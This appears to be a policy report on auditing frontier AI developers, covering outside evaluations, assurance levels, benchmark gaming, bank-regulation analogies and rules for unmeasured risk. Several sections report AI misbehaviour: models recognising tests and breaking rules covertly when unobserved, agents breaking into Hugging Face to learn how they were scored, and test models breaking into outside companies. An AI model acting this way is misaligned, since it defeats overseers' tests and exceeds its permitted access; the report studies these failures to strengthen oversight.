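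Anthropic reports that outside testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its AI R&D judgement. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks in what it calls a preliminary evaluation. METR examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. "Consistent with" is therefore a fair description, but a reader could easily mistake it for confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every failure before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

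The labels for uncertainty are hard to follow from one card to the next. In June Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains" low. In July it described the risk it had assigned to Fable 5, a model from the June release, as "very low". In August it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An auditor would want to see an estimate revised after bad news. But because the labels have no numbers attached, outsiders cannot tell how large the August change was, or whether the different wording in June and July reflected a change in the estimate.

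More direct evidence is possible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. The rate varied from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some kinds of production code. Asking whether agents could replace a whole researcher would not reveal this variation. OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. These are still a developer's own figures, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

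### Levels of assurance

Readers of an outside review need to know how much the reviewers could see and how much they had to trust the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

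Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the two higher levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An auditor today therefore has to trust some of what a developer reports.

The quality of a review depends on the reviewer's independence as well as its access. For its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI still had to approve the published text. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for such work, though companies provide it with access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes a review could withhold that access next time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving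 between auditing and industry, and choose their own measures. They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Some contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from wider auditing.

A level also needs an expiry date. A finding can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. In the invented record, the 1 per cent estimate would lapse if the company gave its agent access to a new network, even before the review date.

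Assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor checked, not how uncertain the risk is. An auditor with full access could establish that a developer followed its method honestly and still find that the method supports any risk estimate between 0.1 and 10 per cent. A standard should therefore have auditors report their range of risk estimates as well as the assurance level.

### Whether documentation improves accuracy

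Companies could learn to write better documents without making better judgements. A strong example is the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in the years before a fatal accident. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that about 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" when BAE handed it over. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the safety case as a way to confirm that.

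The safety case may have done harm by giving people a reason to stop looking for hazards. The same could happen with AI if a developer writes its argument after deciding to release a model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), describes a process at Anthropic in which one team evaluates the model, another criticises the findings, an officer reviews them and the chief executive decides. The internal critics are a real check, but the chief executive's company earns money from the release.

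In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to defend it. A developer should therefore start the record before it has a result, and someone other than its managers should choose the reviewer. Most of the experiments they reviewed used short laboratory tasks, so the findings are only indirect evidence about a large company under commercial pressure.

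The review of Opus 4.6 provides more direct evidence that records help people find errors. METR could identify the coarse answer scale, the one-sided follow-up and the inaccurate sentence only because Anthropic had kept and shared its survey questions, instead of just reporting that its experts considered the risk very low. But Anthropic had already released the model by then, so the record could improve only later judgements.

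A regulator could test whether a developer's records lead to accurate estimates by requiring each record to include a few predictions that can be checked within months. Suppose a developer makes 40 such predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 28 come true. If the developer were well calibrated, about 36 should come true, and the chance of 28 or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000 if the predictions were independent. The regulator would then have grounds to widen the uncertainty ranges on the developer's other estimates, however well documented they were.

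## How measures and judgements are gamed

A developer that knows a regulator will grade its predictions can fill its record with easy ones, and a good score would then be weak evidence that its harder estimates are accurate. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, observing that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials relied on them for control. People usually quote *Goodhart's law* in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

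### Selection and manipulation

A measure can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a safeguard, and each lets through 5 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer tests every version on 100 dangerous requests and picks the one with the fewest failures. That version will show about two failures on average, so the developer will report a failure rate of about 2 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent.

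Now suppose the engineers read the 100 test requests and block those exact wordings. The test shows no failures, but the safeguard still lets through about 5 per cent of other requests. This is manipulation, and the engineers know that the score is now misleading.

A larger test reduces the first error. With 10,000 requests per version, the best of the ten would show a failure rate of about 4.7 per cent. But engineers can block 10,000 wordings almost as easily as 100, so a larger test does little to prevent manipulation. Penalties may deter manipulation, but they don't reduce the effect of luck. Testing the chosen version on new requests that the developer has never seen corrects both errors.

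Selection causes an error that is harder to correct when the test differs from the target. If all the test requests are in English but attackers also write in other languages, the developer will tend to pick the version that does best in English. Retesting it on any number of new English requests would still give a good score.

### Training towards the test

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on the site's ranking. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and selected for the ranking. The public received a different version, which ranked 32nd when the site added it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the site's operators said it should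 have made the difference clearer.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the launch. The site let companies withhold scores they didn't like. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a rival developer, and the site's operators disputed some of the findings.

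There is reasonable evidence that hidden tests help counter gaming. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so a hidden test can also provide evidence that a developer has not gamed a benchmark.

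A test has to stay hidden from the developer. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch had held back a separate set of problems.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from running five tests and publishing only the best result. Medicine has dealt with this problem by making researchers register their main outcome before a trial begins. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop from 57 to 8 per cent.

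### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and change its behaviour in response, without help from its developer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

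The study found that models acted covertly less often when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more often when the researchers made them less aware. If a model broke a rule in 10 per cent of the cases it took to be real and 1 per cent of those it took to be tests, then tests it recognised would show only the 1 per cent rate.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking the test would show |
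|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% |

The 10 and 1 per cent figures are invented. The model would behave just as badly in real use in all three rows, but a regulator who compared the first row with the last would think the model had become much safer.

The same study trained models to avoid covert actions, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The training also made the models mention testing more often, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The study couldn't determine how much.

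Later measurements gave similar results, although they used different tests and so shouldn't be read as a trend. Anthropic reported in late September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 speculated about being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations produced by an automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model sometimes behaved worse. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it decided not to give a formal assessment. It didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

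A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised a test. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention that it may be in a test and then act as if the situation were real. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning tests, the measured rate of recognition would fall, but the model might still recognise them just as often, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

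More realistic tests seem to help. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its models were less likely to treat a test as a test when researchers built it from past user conversations. This method works for everyday failures, such as pretending to have looked something up. It is less useful for catastrophic ones, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to sabotage research or escape its developer's control.

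### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking ability. The early explanation was that OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers, and Freedman and Hadfield (2026) repeated it in early August in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Later that month, after investigating the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, METR concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

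Storing the answers somewhere safer could have solved the problem if the agents had been looking only for the answers. But an agent that finds the scoring rule can exploit it on questions it has never seen, for example by producing work that satisfies an automatic checker without doing the task. Hiding the questions therefore offers little protection, and evaluators would also have to protect the scoring software and check some of the work by another method. METR's finding, though, concerns one incident and rests partly on written reasoning.

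Anthropic's experience offers some evidence for reviewing old records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its logs and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. A review of records is a much stronger check when someone outside the company can start one.

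### Banks' estimates of their own borrowers

Where no reliable test of a risk exists, a company can game the estimate used in its place. The best evidence of this comes from banking, where researchers can compare risk estimates with later losses.

A bank funds itself partly with its owners' money, called *capital*, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital because they consider it more expensive than borrowing, so regulators set a minimum. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international rules. Under its Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold.

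Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test whether banks' estimates of default risk changed when those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans whose estimates affected its capital requirement and others whose estimates did not. Some firms had loans of both kinds from different banks. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default in the next year, but only one gained from a low estimate.

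For the same firm in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. This lowered the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The percentages differ because, under the rules, required capital does not rise in proportion to default risk.

The broader figures show which estimates were wrong. The sample in the study's 2015 draft covered 1,603 banks, and Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans at the 45 that used internal models.

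| | Estimates that affected capital | Estimates that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate, 2008–2012 | 2.1 to 3.0% | 1.9 to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The banks underestimated default rates in every year, in both recession and recovery, when their capital requirements depended on the estimates. Their estimates were about right or slightly cautious when nothing depended on them. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they described as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital required for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

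When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate for that loan didn't change significantly, which suggests that bankers didn't simply type in lower numbers. The error was much larger for loans that banks made in the year after the reform than for those they made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, because once the models determined capital, banks' incentives changed and the models predicted defaults less well. Perhaps lending staff favoured firms that the models rated as safer than they were, which would be a form of selection.

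Banks that were short of capital, and so had most to gain from low risk estimates, gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firm. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also wider where the rules gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues think the most natural conclusion is that banks exploited the rules, but they accept that other explanations are possible.

An AI auditor could adapt the interest rate comparison by checking the risk estimate a company gives the regulator against another estimate the company has made of the same risk. Companies often make a second estimate for a purpose where a low figure doesn't help them, such as deciding how much to spend on security. If that estimate is much higher, the auditor can ask the company to explain the difference.

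### Trading risk and late penalties

Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading shares, bonds and other assets, usually with a measure called *value at risk*. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99 per cent level, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count these larger losses, called exceptions, over the past year and raise the bank's capital requirement if there are too many. They are already comparing banks' estimates with outcomes, as a regulator might want to do for AI.

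*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports these figures for some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. The data cover 497 bank-quarters, each being one bank in one three-month period. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' overall average of 0.54 was close to that rate, but they averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. Their risk estimates were too cautious in calm years and far too low during the financial crisis.

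The crisis surprised everyone, so a high number of exceptions doesn't prove that banks were gaming the measure. Begley and colleagues therefore examined which banks had more of them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. They controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter.

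A bank that was short of capital might also have had a worse model. To separate bad modelling from bad incentives, the researchers used a threshold in the rules. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in the past year is in the "green" zone, and a fifth puts it in the "yellow" zone, where it faces more scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A green bank close to the threshold has a strong reason to avoid another exception. A bank just over the threshold already faces much of the penalty, so it has less to lose by understating its risk. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The quality of their models is unlikely to have changed so sharply at that point.

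The size of the penalty helps to explain why it didn't deter banks. The rules set the requirement at three times the bank's ten-day value at risk, rising to four times after ten or more exceptions. A bank whose true value at risk is $100 million should hold $300 million. If it reports $70 million, it holds $210 million at first, and even at the maximum penalty it holds only $280 million, less than if it had reported accurately. The multiplier alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to underreport, though the bank would also face extra scrutiny and a supervisor could make it correct its model.

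The penalty also comes late. A bank that understates its risk during a crisis saves capital when capital is hardest to raise, and may not be penalised until markets have recovered. If prices stay stable, nobody finds out. The link between low capital and extra exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

Comparing estimates with outcomes therefore detects gaming well, at least when outcomes are frequent, but it does little to deter gaming if the penalty is small or slow. A developer that underestimates the chance of an AI catastrophe would probably face no penalty until the catastrophe happened.

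### Why regulators limited banks' models

The Basel Committee went furthest with *operational risk*, the risk of loss from events such as fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Banks had been allowed to estimate it with their own models. It has more in common with AI catastrophes than loan defaults do, because a few rare events can cause much of the loss and a single bank has little data on them.

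The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed to stop banks using their own models to set their capital for operational risk. The Committee considered the modelling "unduly complex" and concluded that it had left some banks with too little capital. It also found that modelling practices differed so widely that banks' results varied too much and were hard to compare, which eroded confidence in their capital ratios. The replacement combines a figure from the bank's financial statements with its past losses. This measure is cruder and could miss a new danger that appears in neither number, but it leaves the bank far fewer assumptions to choose.

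For most other risks, the committee kept the models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Its final reforms of December 2017 include an *output floor*. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once using its approved models and once using the standard method that regulators set. The figure it uses for capital cannot be lower than 72.5 per cent of the standard one. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and choosing more favourable assumptions for its models would not lower that figure.

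The aim was to reduce unwarranted variation in these calculations, according to a summary from BIS, the international bank for central banks, which hosts the Basel Committee. *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), a defence of the floor by the Brussels research institute CEPS, cites several of the committee's studies in which banks' figures differed by more than their assets could explain.

There is good evidence of the problem that the floor addresses, but little evidence yet of how well the floor works, because regulators are still introducing it. The EU's transition runs until 2032, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. In March 2026 American regulators proposed leaving the floor out of their rules for banks' trading businesses. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that this led to calls for similar treatment in Europe. CEPS argues that the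 American plan is no precedent because it redesigns the whole system and removes most of the advanced modelling for credit risk.

A floor also leaves room for gaming above it. A bank could understate its risk by 15 per cent, about as much as the German study found for capital requirements, and stay well within the 27.5 per cent that the floor allows. A floor needs a standard calculation, too. Banking regulators could base theirs on decades of loan losses, but an AI regulator would have to set the standard figure largely by judgement.

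### Choosing a lenient rater

Companies can also game an assessment by choosing who makes it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's analysts hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could take its business to another agency. Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

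Letting developers choose their verifier inflates ratings even when every verifier is honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe AI model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer assigned one verifier at random would have a 20 per cent chance of a pass. If it could quietly try all five, its chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

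James Lardner, writing for the policy group Demos, proposed an independent office that would assign securities to rating agencies at random and fund itself with a fee on transactions. In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to study such a system, but the regulator never adopted one. One obstacle was deciding how to judge the agencies' performance, since an agency could adjust its methods to suit any benchmark the regulator chose.

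### Who pays the verifier

Proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) also create a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs. Under this bill and similar state schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that assess them, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. Freedman and Hadfield compare IVOs to financial auditors in their case for the bill, but financial auditors have the same conflict, because the companies they audit choose and pay them.

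In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He argues that credit rating agencies, which governments had also certified, lost income immediately when they turned clients away, while any penalty for bad ratings was years off and too small to threaten their survival. Home buyers want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire, but some AI buyers might prefer a lenient verifier because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

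Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs and has Freedman as its chief executive, predicts the opposite. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) says that competition between IVOs leads to "a race to the top on evaluations". That could happen where customers can tell good verifiers from bad ones, for example because products that a careless verifier passed soon fail. For rare catastrophes, customers might wait decades for such a signal.

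Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which isn't a reply to Scholl, partly accepts this. It argues for mandatory verification of catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary harm to people and property. It says that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better, and it calls for rules to protect verifiers' financial independence. The proposal answers Scholl's worry about developers opting out, but not his worry about developers choosing a lenient IVO. But if competition matters less for catastrophic risks, random assignment would lose less by removing it, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

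California's SB 813 addresses part of the conflict of interest. Under the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO still has a reason to please a client that might hire it again. An IVO that earns $2 million a year from a client, whatever it finds, could lose $10 million over five years if one harsh report led the client to hire another assessor.

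In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had said they must be careful with AI companies "because we want them to let us back in". In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control. It also suggested giving several groups the same access as a company's own safety staff, which would make it harder for the company to reward only lenient evaluators.

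### Pooled fees, random assignment and rotation

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund. A developer then could not withhold payment from a critical evaluator, though it could still deny the evaluator access unless a law required it to cooperate. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

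The strongest evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

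The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much pooled funding would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and nobody can repeat a measurement of catastrophic AI risk in the same way. But an AI regulator could repeat parts of an assessment, such as an attempt to get past a safeguard, and use the results to judge the verifier.

Rotation, which requires a company to change its auditor after a fixed period, has weaker support. It limits how much future business an auditor can protect by being lenient, but each new auditor has to learn about the company. In a 2015 study of Italian companies, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years. This problem could be worse in AI, where few organisations have the expertise to assess an advanced model, and even those may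 find each new model unfamiliar.

### Declaring a risk untestable

If a standard treats testable and untestable risks differently, a developer may gain by moving a risk from one category to the other. After a model fails a test, for example, its developer might argue that the test was invalid and that the risk should be assessed by judgement. The developer may be right, since the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions and METR's long tasks stopped giving usable results. But a developer that looks for flaws in a test only after a bad result will tend to keep flawed tests that make its models look safe.

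In accounting, companies have changed the category of an asset under pressure. Managers have discretion over the value of assets in Level 3 of the fair value hierarchy, and separate rules determine whether a company has to use fair value at all. In October 2008, as markets collapsed, the International Accounting Standards Board let banks move some assets out of the fair value category and backdate the move to July. Deutsche Bank used the change to keep about €845 million of losses out of its third-quarter results. This didn't make the loans and securities any safer, although it was legal and disclosed, and there was a serious argument that prices in a panic were unreliable.

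The medical evidence on registration suggests a partial remedy. A developer could name its tests before running them and state what would make a result invalid, such as cheating or broken tasks above a set rate. It could still discover an unexpected flaw, but it would have to explain why it hadn't looked for that flaw earlier. An auditor could also check whether the developer had accepted the same test when an earlier model passed it. No study has tested this remedy on AI developers, and it would fail if developers faced lighter requirements once a risk was classed as untestable.

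## What a standard can require when a risk stays unmeasured

A developer may run every available test, build a risk model, consult experts and still not know whether a risk is below the limit. A standard needs a rule for that case, and that rule determines who bears the consequences of not knowing. If the developer may release its model anyway, the public will suffer any harm that nobody foresaw. If the developer has to wait, it loses revenue and its customers go without any benefits the model would have provided.

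| Rule | What happens when the evidence is inconclusive | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and proceed | The developer releases the model and records what it doesn't know | The public |
| Accept a qualitative rating | The developer releases the model if it rates the risk low enough in words | The public, if the rating is too generous |
| Add a safety margin | The developer raises its estimate before comparing it with the limit | The developer, more so when uncertainty is large |
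| Presume the threshold is crossed | The developer protects the model as if it were dangerous until evidence shows otherwise | The developer and its customers |
| Restrict or stop | The developer withholds the model or limits who can use it | The developer and everyone the model would have helped |
| Require set safeguards | The developer installs listed protections whatever its estimate | The developer, and the public if the list is wrong |
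| Shift the cost of harm | The developer releases the model but must pay for damage or insure against it | The developer and its insurers up to their limits, the public beyond them |

A standard can combine several of these requirements. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can rate a risk qualitatively, but must add a safety margin and must not proceed if the risk then looks unacceptable.

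Disclosure usually costs developers less than other rules. Accountants use a version of it when they describe a liability in the notes without recording it on the balance sheet. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it sets no limit on risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to supply the evidence for better rules later, but that argument is weaker for risks that may give no early warning.

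Qualitative ratings avoid false precision, but two developers can use "moderate" for risks that differ a hundredfold. A standard could define each word as a range of probabilities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel uses "very unlikely" for a chance of up to 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" for up to 1 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers interpreted such words as less extreme than their definitions, but came closer to the definitions when the numbers appeared beside the words. Even the panel's lowest category would be far too broad for catastrophic AI risk, since it covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

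### A limit needs a statistic

Even a numerical limit is incomplete until the standard specifies which number has to be below it. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries, reports that American nuclear regulators use the same figure for serious damage to a reactor's core. A developer's median estimate is 1 in 20,000, meaning it thinks the true risk is equally likely to be higher or lower. It also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is above 1 in 2,000.

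Modellers often describe this kind of uncertainty with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Errors then work as multiples, so the true risk is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, which gives the spread, σ:

σ = ln(95th percentile/median)/1.645 = ln(10)/1.645 ≈ 1.40

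The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, because a few very high values pull it up:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.00005 × e^0.98 ≈ 0.00013

| Statistic | Yearly risk | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Mean | About 1.3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 95th percentile | 5 in 10,000 | Fails |

The same evidence can therefore permit or forbid a release. These figures imply about a 31 per cent chance that the true risk is above the limit, which a standard based on the median would not account for.

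The mean is best suited to a regulator that cares about expected harm. If the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000, the overall chance of a disaster next year is 1 in 10,000, which is the mean. American nuclear regulators generally compare mean estimates with their safety goals for this reason. But the mean depends heavily on the highest values, which usually have the least evidence behind them. If the developer's 95th percentile were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the mean would double to about 2.6 in 10,000 while the median stayed the same.

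A limit on the 95th percentile is stricter, and it allows for the possibility that the regulator might be unlucky as well as wrong on average. But experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the figure they call the 95th percentile may be a lower percentile.

The choice of statistic also affects what a developer wants to find out. Under a median rule, this developer has already passed and gains nothing by studying the worst cases. Under a mean rule, it would pass if it could bring its 95th percentile below about 1 in 2,900 with the same median. It could do that through an honest study that ruled out the highest values, or by claiming to be more certain without evidence. A standard that uses the mean or a high percentile therefore needs someone independent to check the range.

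### The EU's safety margin

The EU's Code of Practice names no statistic, but it does require a margin. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must allow for uncertainty about three things when they decide whether a risk is acceptable:

- the source of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or similar assessments proved wrong in the past;
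- the protections, which someone might get around, switch off or subvert.

The allowance for error in the assessment matters most for risks without reliable tests. A developer has to consider how wrong its own method may be, not just assume its test result is correct and leave some room for bad luck.

Samwald and colleagues give no formula, so here is an invented example. A developer estimates 0.002 successful attacks a year, against a limit of 0.01. It thinks better tools could make attackers 1.5 times as successful before the next assessment. Its past estimates of this kind were typically half the true value. Its safeguards let through 5 per cent of dangerous requests in tests, but it thinks 10 per cent is plausible against determined attackers. The adjusted estimate is:

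0.002 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 0.012 attacks a year

The model was well within the limit before the adjustment but exceeds it afterwards. Multiplying all three factors assumes that the errors all occur together, which may be too cautious if they are unrelated. But they could share a cause, such as a model that recognises tests.

The requirement is weak because the developer chooses the size of the margin. The developer must describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before release, so officials can at least ask why one company doubled its estimate and another added a tenth. A regulator should also check that the company hasn't counted the same allowance in both its range and its margin, or left it out of both because each team assumed the other had included it.

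The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have already reached, and to state the assumptions behind that estimate. If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, they must act before proceeding.

### Required safeguards instead of an estimate

A standard can avoid some of the argument about probability by requiring protections directly. To prevent the theft of AI models, the Code requires signatories to name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out and then apply a list of security measures. They may depart from the list only by using an alternative that achieves the same objective. An auditor can check most of this without knowing how likely a theft is.

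British nuclear regulators rely less on numerical limits than American regulators do. Behrens and Özcan explain that operators must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and can justify stopping only if a further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth.

ALARP still needs rough estimates, but a wide range of them can lead to the same decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage if the chance was 1 in 1,000, and $5 million if it was 1 in 10,000. Even in the second case, the cost is only twice the benefit, which British law wouldn't normally consider disproportionate, so the developer should install the safeguard either way.

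A standard that requires specific safeguards still depends on someone knowing that they work. A claim that a safeguard would halve the chance of harm is itself an estimate, and attackers can adapt to the safeguards on the list. A fixed list may also become the most that companies do, because a company that has installed everything on it has no further duty to look for dangers. Required safeguards are probably most useful as a minimum alongside a risk estimate, which is how nuclear regulators use them.

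### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have already acted on dangers they hadn't confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was that capable, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. It called the decision precautionary and provisional.

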